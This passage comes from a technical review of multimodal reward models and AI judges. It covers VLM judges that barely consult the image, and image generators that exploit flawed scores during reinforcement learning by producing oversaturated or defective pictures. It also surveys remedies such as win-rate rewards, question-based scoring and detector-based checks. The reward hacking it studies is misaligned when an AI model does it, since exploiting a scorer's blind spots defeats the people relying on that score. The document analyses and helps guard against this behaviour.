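| GPT-4o | 66.5 / 65.5 | 94% | 61.1 / 57.9 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 / 64.9 | 88% | 56.3 / 53.7 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 / 62.5 | 82% | 59.5 / 55.4 | 58% |

On VL-RewardBench, the judges score only a little above chance, and between 29% and 42% of that margin comes from the image. "Nearly blind" therefore describes their results on the first benchmark better. The scalar models of Li, Wen and colleagues kept between 88% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy when the image was removed at test time.

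Zou and colleagues trace the problem to judges' preference for informative answers. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. The correct answer is that the name isn't visible, while the other answer gives an invented name, supposedly written on a bench. The judge chooses the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly answers that the name can't be determined. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer and in 26.3% of the others. Those others make up only 32% of the benchmark, so they have less effect on the overall figure.

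These judges write their verdicts and have no scalar head, so replacing the score with text isn't enough to make a model check the image. Explicitly asking for the check helps more. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o correct both answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected version, which raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, accuracy rose to 45.3%, still below chance.

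Removing the image is an imperfect test of whether a judge uses it, because a verdict can change for reasons unrelated to what the image shows. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) asked thirteen VLM judges to decide, from a sentence alone, whether a phrase in it was literal or figurative. Adding an image of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the labels, and an image of the opposite reading changed 19.4%. Where the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences matched the readings shown, so the judges were responding mostly to the presence of an image rather than its content.

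Testing a judge by swapping the answers instead of the image doesn't prove that it uses the image either. *MJ1* (2026) trains a judge to write down what it observes in the image and rewards verdicts that reverse when the two answers swap places. *MJ1* acknowledges that a judge could pass this check with text that has nothing to do with the image.

A cleaner test would keep the question and both answers but change the image so that the other answer becomes correct. For "What colour is the mug?", the answers could be "black" and "red", with one photograph of a black mug and one of a red mug. As in Winoground, a scorer would get credit only if it chose correctly both times. A scorer that used only the text would fail because it would choose the same answer for both photographs.

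### VL-MDR: choosing what to score

*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VL-MDR, a fast scorer designed to first predict what matters for each request and then base the score on that. Its 21 dimensions include object counting, object location, relations between objects, common-sense reasoning and harmful content.

The model is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and uses two of its vectors. The vector at the end of the question, which has access to the image, determines which three dimensions are most relevant and how much weight each gets. The vector at the end of the answer provides a score for every dimension. The reward is

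R = Σ_k α_k × σ(s_k)

where s_k is the answer's score on dimension k, σ is the sigmoid, and the weights α_k add up to 1 over the three chosen dimensions.

Suppose the reward for a question about cups on a table weights counting at 0.5, location at 0.3 and attributes at 0.2. An answer with a wrong count but a good description might score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.55. One with the right count and a vaguer description might score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.79. A good description can't easily make up for a wrong count, and a developer can see from the separate scores why the first answer received the lower reward.

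VL-MDR scores 73.1% on VL-RewardBench, one pair ahead of Skywork-VL-Reward, an ordinary scalar model that scores 73.0%. VL-MDR's results are more even across the benchmark's three categories, and its average over them is 71.8%, compared with 68.8% for Skywork-VL-Reward. UnifiedReward-Think also averages 71.8%, but it writes out its reasoning and needs more than twice the computing time.

Overlap between training and test data may have raised VL-MDR's score on VL-RewardBench. Li, Fan and colleagues, who trained linear heads on a frozen backbone, found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 items overlap with RLAIF-V, one of VL-MDR's seven training data sources. Models they had fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those items, while models that had never seen the data scored 60% to 64%.

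Comparisons between versions of VL-MDR are more informative, because Chen and colleagues trained every version on the same 200,000 pairs. The version with a single scalar score reached 64.6% on VL-RewardBench. A version that predicted 21 scores and selected the relevant ones reached 68.7% without labels for which answer was better on each dimension. Adding those labels gave the full version, which reached 70.8%, so about two thirds of the gain came without them. Unlike the results of Li, Wen and colleagues, this suggests that the readout matters too, although learning to predict the relevant dimensions also gave the model extra supervision.

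Chen and colleagues' data filtering could discourage use of the image. They kept the 321,000 of 414,000 pairs on which three VLM judges all agreed with the original label. If those judges favour informative answers, as Zou and colleagues' did, the filter would tend to discard pairs in which the plainer answer won because the more informative one contradicted the image. The reweighting method would have emphasised those pairs.

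A reward model that scores answers without using the image can still do well on a benchmark. Li, Fan and colleagues split a set of edited captions into two halves, one with edits that CLIP could detect and one with edits that it mostly missed, and trained a head on each. The two heads scored within a point of each other on Multimodal RewardBench but 6.4 points apart at judging hallucinations.

The score for a dimension named "object counting" could reflect whether the answer states a number confidently, rather than a count of the objects, if confident numbers usually predicted the label in training. Swapping the image would show which of the 21 scores depend on it.

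## What image generators learn when trained on these scores

Reinforcement learning often runs for thousands of steps. A feature that the reward model scores slightly too high becomes a little more common at each step, and a mistake that doesn't lower the score can spread because the reward doesn't discourage it.

### From scores to updates

Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method borrowed from language-model training. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of images, and the scorer gives image i a score r_i. The image's advantage is

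A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative one less likely, with a larger effect when the advantage is further from zero. Subtracting the mean removes any part of the score that depends only on the prompt, so a fixed bias toward certain captions does no harm here, but a bias toward polished images remains.

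Suppose, as before, that a scorer gives polished images 3 extra points, adds 0.2 for the right number of stop signs and subtracts 0.2 for a wrong number. A group of four contains every combination:

| Image | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Polished, right count | 3.2 | 1.12 |
| Polished, wrong count | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| Plain, right count | 0.2 | −0.86 |
| Plain, wrong count | −0.2 | −1.12 |

Training on this group makes the polished picture with a sign missing more likely and the plain, correct picture less likely. The problem can persist because a generator can usually exaggerate something further. If stronger colours earn even half a point, they outweigh the 0.4 points between a right and a wrong count. If polish had an upper limit, the problem would eventually correct itself, because once all the images were equally polished, only the count would separate them, and the advantages would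 be 1 for a right count and −1 for a wrong one.

### Four rewards for the same generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on four rewards and tracked how other scorers rated its images. The rewards were HPSv2 (which they call HPS), the object detector Grounding DINO, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt (ORM), and HPS combined with the detector. Each run was meant to last about 3,000 steps.

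Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score, while the detector and ORM scores fell. The pictures had vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often so saturated that they looked unreal. The scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

By contrast, the detector and ORM runs each raised their own reward, while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a predictor of image quality, all declined. These generators drew simpler, less varied scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still looked saturated.

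All four generators also drew distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged objects, including a human body with a bear's head. A detector can find a racket even if its frame is bent, and a scorer that rewards colour may barely respond to the frame.

### Defects that cost nothing

To test this, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, and people had marked one as free of structural defects and the other as defective. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

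| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The accuracies are similar for different reasons. HPS always scored the two images differently, but it ranked the clean one higher hardly more often than chance. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", it gave the clean image 0.280 and the defective one 0.299. The detector often produced ties, as it did here by giving both images 1.0. When the detector did separate a pair, it usually scored the clean image higher (46 times out of 59), and so did UnifiedReward (86 out of 110). In GRPO, tied images in a group all have zero advantage, so training on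 the detector would mostly leave defects alone. HPS would push the generator more or less randomly towards or away from defects, and the aesthetic score would on balance encourage them.

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, the last scorer in the table, to fill the gap. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "No" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They used a language model to refine the wording of that question, without training Qwen's weights. The language model repeatedly examined the images that Qwen misjudged with the current wording, proposed new wordings and kept the ones that worked best.

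The 80% is probably too high. The tuning set had about 200 samples of clean and defective images, and the paper describes no separate test set, so the question may have been tuned on the same 202 pairs used to test it. Choosing the best of many wordings favours those that happen to suit this set, even though a few sentences of instructions are too short to encode 200 images. The comparison also doesn't include a score for the original wording, so it is unclear how much the tuning contributed.

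Adding ArtifactReward during training gives better evidence, because other models judged the results. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades generated images, adding it improved realism for every reward and both sizes of Janus-Pro. Aesthetic ratings usually fell, as one would expect if the pictures became less saturated. But ArtifactReward's question is only about artifacts and doesn't include the prompt, so three flawless stop signs would get full marks even if the user had requested four.

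### Did the generators get worse?

Under Hong and colleagues' definition, reward hacking must damage performance on the real goal. Their own WISE results make it less clear that this happened. In those results, consistency measures how well the image fits the prompt, and higher is better in every column.

| Janus-Pro trained on | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
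| No reward | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

With the 1-billion-parameter model, training on HPS improved both consistency and realism. If GPT-4o's grades are a fair measure of the goal, this generator got better overall, even though its colours were too strong and some objects were deformed. The result is still consistent with the narrower claim that the generator exploited particular flaws in the score while improving elsewhere.

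Training the 7-billion-parameter model with HPS lowered both measures, which supports the original criticism. The benefit from ArtifactReward was similar in the larger and smaller models, but the effect of HPS was not, although Hong and colleagues say the larger model's results mirror the smaller one's.

WISE is also a poor test of whether a picture gets counts, details and relations between regions right. One of its prompts is "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", and a good answer shows mooncakes, so a picture can earn a high grade for consistency without an exact count or a particular arrangement. A second benchmark has a separate score for how well image and text correspond. Training on HPS left that score almost unchanged for the smaller model (0.506 to 0.507) and lowered it from 0.542 to 0.521 for the larger one.

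*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in two generators trained on a mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old and weak model, improved on GenEval from 0.42 to 0.51 overall and from 0.35 to 0.44 on counting. FLUX.1 Dev, a much stronger model, fell from 0.66 to 0.54 overall and from 0.74 to 0.52 on counting.

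One explanation is that a crude score is enough to correct a weak generator's obvious mistakes, because a picture with recognisable objects tends to be both more attractive and more faithful to the prompt. A stronger generator makes fewer such mistakes, so more of the remaining improvement in score comes from colour and finish. However, the two generators were trained on different mixtures of the rewards and differ in many ways besides strength.

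Strong generators can also train on a preference score for some time without becoming less faithful to the prompt. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) evaluated a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that other developers had trained on PickScore. Its GenEval score was 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the original, and it also rendered text in images more accurately. PickScore is no better than chance at judging position, so the GenEval improvement probably came from other parts of the benchmark or from a general gain in drawing recognisable objects. Su and colleagues saw the same generator's GenEval accuracy fall after training with their preference-only scorer, but they had switched guidance off.

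### Dividing by a small number

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and found that the score kept rising after the images began to become severely oversaturated, at around step 160. When they used UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. They attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

Suppose four images have scores of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284. The mean is 0.2825 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a standard deviation a hundred times larger but give the same advantages. Sun and colleagues give a similar example with two sets of CLIP scores. The generator updates just as strongly in both cases, even if a difference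 of 0.001 is only noise in the scorer.

Images for the same prompt often look alike, so a pointwise scorer gives them nearly equal scores. Dividing by the small standard deviation of those scores turns trivial gaps into large updates, which Wang and colleagues call an illusory advantage. HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and images from the generator trained on HPSv2 collapsed sooner, which fits this explanation.

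Small gaps aren't always noise, however. In the stop-sign example, once the images were equally polished, dividing by the standard deviation would turn a difference of 0.4 into a full-strength signal for counting. Whether the division helps depends on how reliable the small gaps are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for text. It found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity with a noisy Bradley-Terry style reward, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

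The formula may not describe the software that many of these experiments use. According to Lee and colleagues, the Flow-GRPO code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than of each group. If a batch contained just the two groups above, its standard deviation would be 0.081, and the best image would have an advantage of 0.02 in the group with nearly equal scores and 1.86 in the other. Wang and colleagues built their baselines on Flow-GRPO. If they kept that setting, trivial gaps in score influenced their baselines less than the explanation requires.

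Two sets of runs with FLUX.1-dev, both using a version of HPSv2 combined with CLIP, are compatible with the idea that the division matters. The counting score fell by 22 points in Sun and colleagues' baseline, which normalises within each group, and stayed level in Wang and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run. But the runs also differed in their prompts, their training algorithms, and the version and weight of HPSv2.

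### Win rates in place of scores

Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with the results of a tournament. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate:

w_i = (number of comparisons image i wins) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of images. GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages as before. The judge, UnifiedReward-Think, examines both images together. All the generators below started from FLUX.1-dev, and the first column of results is from UniGenBench, a benchmark by the same team that has Gemini 2.5 Pro check specific details of each prompt.

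| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | GenEval counting | GenEval position | GenEval attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 71.6 | 18.5 | 42.3 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 | 21.0 | 34.8 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 71.8 | 19.0 | 40.8 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 | 21.3 | 49.5 |
| Win rates | 69.5 | 70.5 | 74.1 | 26.0 | 57.3 |

The HPSv2 row is some of the clearest evidence that training on a preference score can make a generator follow prompts less accurately. Counting fell by almost 9 points and attribute binding by more than 7. On T2I-CompBench, numeracy fell by 5.5 points and two-dimensional placement by 6, while texture and shape improved. PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor all scored the HPSv2-trained generator's images higher than the original generator's, so a developer who checked HPSv2 against another preference scorer would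 have missed these declines.

The generator trained on win rates did best on every measure in the table. When the researchers reversed 10% of the judge's decisions at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. With eight images per group, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the effect of spreading rewards out between 0 and 1, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason win rates help. Four images that the judge ranks without contradictions have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for the original scores of 0.281 to 0.284.

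Win rates do change the result when one image scores far above the others. With scores of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.300, the top image has an advantage of 1.72, compared with 1.34 under win rates. An image with heavily saturated colours then gets no larger an advantage than one that is only slightly better than the rest. This may slow the drift toward extremes, but it can't reverse it if the judge itself ranks saturated images higher.

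Another experiment separates the effect of the tournament from that of the new judge. Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates, with the higher-scoring image winning each comparison. The dark style became much less pronounced, which they take as evidence that relative comparison is the key to stability. But the UniGenBench score rose by only 0.7 points, from 63.6 to 64.3, and changing the judge added another 5.1. Most of the improvement in following prompts therefore came from better judgements about the images.

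### Ignoring small gaps and limiting each update

Sun and colleagues keep the scalar scores and make small gaps count for less. With Δ for an image's score minus the group mean, their method, Super-Linear Advantage Shaping, uses

A = sign(Δ) × |Δ|^(1 + γ)

and then normalises over the batch. With γ = 1, an image whose score is 0.15 above the mean has 10,000 times the advantage of one that is 0.0015 above it, instead of 100 times. FLUX.1 Dev's GenEval score rose to 0.67 with this change, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary method and 0.66 before training.

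Counting recovered only to 0.64, still 10 points below the untrained generator. The formula may be part of the reason, because it squares the gaps between scores. If polish adds 3 points to an image's score and the right count adds 0.4, polish has 7.5 times the effect in an ordinary update and 56 times after squaring. The method suppresses small gaps whether they come from noise or from a real error, such as a missing stop sign.

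*GRPO-Guard* (2025) traces over-optimisation to a different part of the algorithm. GRPO calculates the ratio of an image's likelihood under the new version of the generator to its likelihood under the old one, and stops rewarding a change once this ratio passes a set limit. In image generators the ratio averages slightly below 1, so images with a positive advantage seldom reach the upper limit, and GRPO usually keeps rewarding the change. If the limits were 0.9 and 1.1 and the ratios centred on 0.95, for example, the ratio would have to rise by 0.15 to reach the upper limit but fall by only 0.05 to reach the lower one. The paper's remedy recentres the ratios and keeps any single step of the drawing process from dominating the update.

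*GARDO* (2025) reports that the KL penalty, the more familiar restraint, reduces reward hacking but makes learning much slower. GARDO penalises the generator only where the reward looks uncertain, and periodically updates the version of the generator it uses for comparison. It reached 0.95 on GenEval in 400 steps without doing worse on scorers it hadn't trained on. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, also describes DDRL, a method that ties the generator to a body of data during training and was tested using more than a million GPU-hours.

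These restraints can limit how far a generator goes in exploiting a flawed score. They don't supply the count that the score leaves out.

### A separate target for each prompt

Reward hacking also occurs without GRPO. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator by passing gradients directly through the scorers, with no group normalisation, and its single-reward baselines still collapsed quickly. So the illusory advantage can't be the only cause of reward hacking.

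Their own explanation is that prompts differ in the highest score a good image can reach, while the usual loss has the same target C for all of them:

loss = C − Σ_k w_k R_k(x)

where R_k is scorer k and w_k its weight. A plain object on a white background may never deserve the score of a detailed landscape, and a generator that keeps pushing toward it will find shortcuts. C itself can't be to blame, because a constant has no effect on the gradient. The trouble is that this loss never tells the generator to stop.

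Ba and colleagues set a separate stopping point for each prompt. The generator draws 50 images for the prompt, and several scorers rate them. The target is the Pareto front, which contains every image for which no other image scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. If three images score (0.9, 0.6), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.5) for prompt match and quality, the first two are on the front because each has the highest score on one measure. The third is not, because both of the others score higher on both measures. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points with the least total movement, then pairs the weaker images with points on the front. As the weaker images' scores approach those points, the loss shrinks and so do the training updates to the generator.

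The method also uses an agent based on GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse, remove the responsible scorer and return to an earlier version of the generator. This eliminated CLIP and HPS and left ICT and HP, which the same team had built in 2025. Ba and colleagues call those two strong because they predict preferences with 88% accuracy, but the test includes the team's own dataset, Pick-High, in which the richest image ranks first by design.

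To detect hacking, the paper counts how often a trained generator's image beats the original generator's on all the scorers at once. One scorer isn't enough because, after training on HPS alone, the new image had the higher HPS score for 88% of prompts but the higher CLIP score for only 37%. With all four scorers, the full method's image beat the original's on every score for 17.1% of prompts, and the best alternative's did for 13.7%. Ten annotators preferred the full method's images to the original generator's 76% of the time and to the HP-only version's 61% of the time. The annotators considered both fidelity to the prompt and appeal, so their preferences don't show whether counts and positions improved.

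### Comparing the prompt with no prompt

Lee and colleagues take the reward from the generator itself. The generator has learned to remove noise from pictures, so one can add noise to a finished image and measure the generator's error in identifying that noise. An earlier method, SOLACE, rewards images when this error is low. But noise is easy to remove from simple pictures, whatever the prompt. When Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on such a reward, its pictures became simpler and its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.47.

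CANDOR, their alternative, compares the error with and without the prompt:

D = log(error without the prompt) − log(error with the prompt)

A plain picture with errors of 0.20 and 0.16 and a busy one with errors of 0.40 and 0.32 both get a D of 0.22, because the picture's difficulty cancels out. CrossPairs use the same principle when they score one image under two captions.

Among images for the same GenEval prompt, D ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the simpler reward. Training on this weak signal raised the GenEval score only from 0.69 to 0.71, though accuracy in rendering text rose from 0.63 to 0.70. Applying CANDOR to the generator already trained on PickScore raised text accuracy from 0.73 to 0.76 and left the GenEval score nearly unchanged, at 0.74 compared with 0.75 before.

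## Judges that reason, ask questions or run detectors

A judge can write out its reasons, answer a list of questions about the picture, or measure positions with an object detector, instead of turning the picture into a number in one step. These methods give it more chances to detect a missing stop sign, but they take more compute than a scalar head, and several still overlook details.

### Written ratings on the shared-image test

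Three of the judges that Su and colleagues ran on their shared-image test have no scalar head. VQAScore uses the probability that a VLM answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. UnifiedReward, which learned from ratings of single images and comparisons of pairs, writes a whole-number rating. UnifiedReward-Think writes out its reasoning before giving a judgment. Its developers trained it only to compare two images, so Su and colleagues had to prompt it to rate one at a time.

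The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns are Su and colleagues' scalar models, both built on Qwen3-2B.

| Test | VQAScore | UnifiedReward | UnifiedReward-Think | Scalar, preference pairs only | Scalar, with CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 72.9 | 75.9 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SugarCrepe, something added | 92.3 | 92.1 | 81.8 | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| SugarCrepe, something replaced | 88.8 | 88.9 | 77.0 | 88.1 | 92.8 |
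| SugarCrepe, two things swapped | 86.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| CV-Bench relations | 79.2 | 69.2 | 63.2 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| WhatsUp | 84.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| Average of these six | 84.0 | 81.0 | 71.7 | 80.9 | 86.8 |
| Average with counting | 79.2 | 77.2 | 69.6 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Preference accuracy | 56.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

UnifiedReward writes a rating, but with counting excluded it averages almost exactly the same as the scalar model trained on preference pairs alone. VQAScore averages 3 points higher than that scalar model, but it is a VLM with no preference training, and Qwen3-2B averaged 90.0% before its own preference training. The scalar model trained with CrossPairs has a higher average than any of the three judges. The models differ in backbone and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the output format, but it shows that a scalar head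 doesn't necessarily do worse.

The three judges are also poor at predicting human choices. VQAScore never learned what people find attractive. Su and colleagues suggest that UnifiedReward does poorly because it rates images in whole numbers, so two images often get the same rating. As with the ratings of edits, the size of this effect depends on how the test treats ties, and Su and colleagues don't state how it treats them.

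UnifiedReward-Think predicts preferences less well than CLIP and beats it by only 1.4 points on the shared-image test. This is weak evidence against reasoning, because the model wasn't trained for the task and its answers were sometimes in the wrong format. When used as intended, to compare two images, it produced the win rates that gave Wang and colleagues their best generator.

### The tree and the bench

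*AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a written rating can miss a relation. It compares two images generated for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". The tree hides part of the bench in only one of them. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open VLM, rated each image from 0 to 10 using a standard set of instructions called VIEScore. Both images scored 0.848 after rescaling to between 0 and 1.

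Next they asked the same VLM "Does the tree partially hide the bench?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This time the wrong image scored 0.592 and the correct one 0.914, so the VLM must have had enough information to tell the images apart, but its overall rating didn't reflect that information.

An overall rating has to cover whether there is a tree, whether there is a bench, how they are arranged and how good the picture looks. A VLM could detect that the bench is in full view and still give the image 8 out of 10, because most of the picture is right. Rounding can then hide any small deduction. The score of 0.848 is about the geometric mean of 8 and 9 on a 0–1 scale, so it probably combines two whole-number ratings. Generating the rating as text doesn't help with either problem, since the judge still has to reduce many observations to one or two numbers.

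The specific question removed the competing influence of everything else in the picture. Huang and colleagues also changed the readout from a written number to a probability. This also mattered because the wrong image scored above 0.5, so a judge that gave the more likely word as its answer would have output "Yes" for both images, producing another tie.

The wording of a question can also change the verdict. Huang and colleagues showed a picture of a hand and scissors with a misplaced shadow to BAGEL, a model that both generates images and answers questions about them. When they asked whether the picture contained mistakes, BAGEL answered that it matched the prompt. It identified the shadow when they told it that there were mistakes and asked it to find them. Telling a model that there are mistakes could also lead it to invent faults in a correct picture.

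### Turning a prompt into questions

Huang and colleagues turned the idea into a reward called DVReward. A language model splits each prompt into questions about its content, such as which objects are present and where they are, and adds questions about visual quality. It tries to make them concrete, so "Is the coffee hot?" becomes "Is there steam rising from the cup?" A VLM answers each question, with the score

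v = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

and the reward is

reward = √(average content score × average quality score)

Averaging brings back some of the original problem. Suppose the tree prompt leads to five content questions, and both images score 0.95 on four of them. On the fifth, about hiding the bench, they score 0.592 and 0.914. The content averages are then 0.88 and 0.94. If both images score 0.90 for quality, the rewards are 0.89 and 0.92, so a gap of 0.32 on the decisive question shrinks to 0.03. If the wrong image scored 0.97 for quality instead, it would get the higher reward.

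A badly chosen question can also make the reward inaccurate. If a question asks whether steam is visible, a picture of hot coffee without steam would lose points, even though the prompt doesn't require steam. Huang and colleagues filter the questions before training, which should remove some of these.

In reinforcement learning, DVReward's questions worked better as a reward than VIEScore's overall ratings from the same VLM. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score rose from 79.8 to 82.9 with VIEScore and to 86.0 with DVReward. BAGEL's fell from 84.0 to 81.7 with VIEScore and rose to 85.1 with DVReward. HPSv3 and UnifiedReward lowered BAGEL's score slightly, to 83.4 and 83.7. But on the short prompts of TIIF-Bench, another test of how well images follow instructions, UnifiedReward raised BAGEL's score from 75.2 to 79.2, slightly more than DVReward, which raised it to 78.9.

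When Huang and colleagues replaced the probabilities with yes-or-no answers, BAGEL's GenEval score stayed at its starting value of 84.0. The difference from the 85.1 reached with probabilities is small and could partly be chance, but it fits the tree example, in which the probabilities differed for two images that would both have received a "Yes".

### Measuring positions before judging them

A VLM that answers questions must still locate the objects in an image. *SpatialReward* (Sashuai Zhou, Qiang Zhou and colleagues, 2026) relies more on detectors for this. It presents a three-stage reward model for text-to-image generation, which works differently from the editing judge of the same name by Long and colleagues.

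First, a fine-tuned VLM translates the prompt into a list of requirements. For "a red mug to the left of two plates", the list would contain one red mug, two plates and the relation "left of". It can also include things that the picture must not show. To create the training data for this stage, GPT-4o wrote matching prompts for about 100,000 such lists.

Second, specialised models check the picture against the list. An object detector draws boxes around the mug and the plates, and the count score is e^(−error), which gives partial credit for a near miss. Other models estimate which way an object faces and how far away it is, and read any lettering. To check colour, the system crops the picture to the box around the mug and has CLIP choose the best colour. CLIP is bad at matching colours to objects, but cropping largely avoids this problem because little besides the mug is left in the image.

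Third, a VLM receives the boxes and the results of the checks, reasons in writing about each relation and gives it a score. Fixed rules would be enough for many cases of "left of" but have trouble with distinctions such as "on" versus "above". The final reward is the total score for the required relations minus the total for the excluded ones.

Sashuai Zhou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with this reward and five others, using the same 100,000 prompts about spatial relations. The table shows four of the alternatives. SpatRelBench is the team's own benchmark, which also tests orientation, depth and the placement of text.

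| Reward | GenEval | GenEval counting | GenEval position | SpatRelBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| PickScore | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| ImageReward | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| SpatialReward | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

SpatialReward almost eliminated the generator's position errors on GenEval. But UnifiedReward did better on counting and came fairly close overall, so a model that writes a single rating can be a useful reward. Using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL as the judge lowered the generator's GenEval score but slightly raised its SpatRelBench score.

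Training on ImageReward raised the generator's accuracy on position from 0.28 to 0.70, which is surprising because ImageReward scores only about 52% on the position tests with one image and two captions. In the experiment by Ba and colleagues, it raised a related generator's accuracy on position by only 3 points. ImageReward may give a weak signal about position that builds up when every training prompt specifies a relation. A bias toward certain captions may also hide part of its ability to judge position in the tests with one image. Either way, a score near chance on those tests doesn't prove that a model is useless for training a generator to place objects correctly.

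GenEval and SpatRelBench both rely on detectors or similar specialised models, as SpatialReward does, so part of SpatialReward's lead on them could come from pictures that suit such models. Human labels provide a more independent test. Annotators marked 500 pictures from GPT-4o as right or wrong about the requested relations, and SpatialReward agreed with them 79% of the time, compared with 74% for VisionReward, the next best scorer, and 72% for UnifiedReward. SpatialReward still misjudged about one picture in five, which is a much weaker result than the 0.98 on GenEval suggests.

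The detectors contribute most of the benefit. Without them, the trained generator's GenEval score was 70.3%, compared with 95.2% for the full system. Leaving out the written reasoning lowered it by only 1 point. On SpatRelBench, whose relations are more complicated, accuracy fell from 37.1% to 21.6% without the detectors and to 27.9% without the reasoning. (The same paper's main results give the full system 42% on that benchmark, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

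### How an early mistake reaches the score

Each stage depends on the one before it. If the first stage leaves "partially hides" out of the list for the tree prompt, no later stage will check it, and a picture that gets it wrong loses no points. If a prompt asks for four stop signs and the detector misses one, a correct picture gets a count score of 0.37, while a picture with five signs gets the full 1. The reasoning stage then receives the wrong count as fact.

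Small error rates add up across stages and relations. Suppose the first stage handles a relation correctly 95% of the time, and the detector and the reasoning are each right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three stages succeed for 77% of relations, and they get every relation right in only 35% of prompts with four relations.

*REVEALER* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how one kind of early mistake affects the verdict. Its judge is a single model that goes through the elements of a prompt, such as an object, a colour or a location. For each element, it draws a box around the relevant part of the picture, explains in writing whether that part matches the prompt, and gives a score between 0 and 1.

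The training data came from EvalMuse-40K, a collection of images in which people had marked whether each element of the prompt was present. The detector Grounding DINO added bounding boxes, and GPT-4o added explanations. The model first learned the answer format from 5,000 examples, then trained with reinforcement learning on 20,000 cases it had at least partly misjudged. The reward combined the format of the answer, the accuracy of the boxes and the squared error of the scores.

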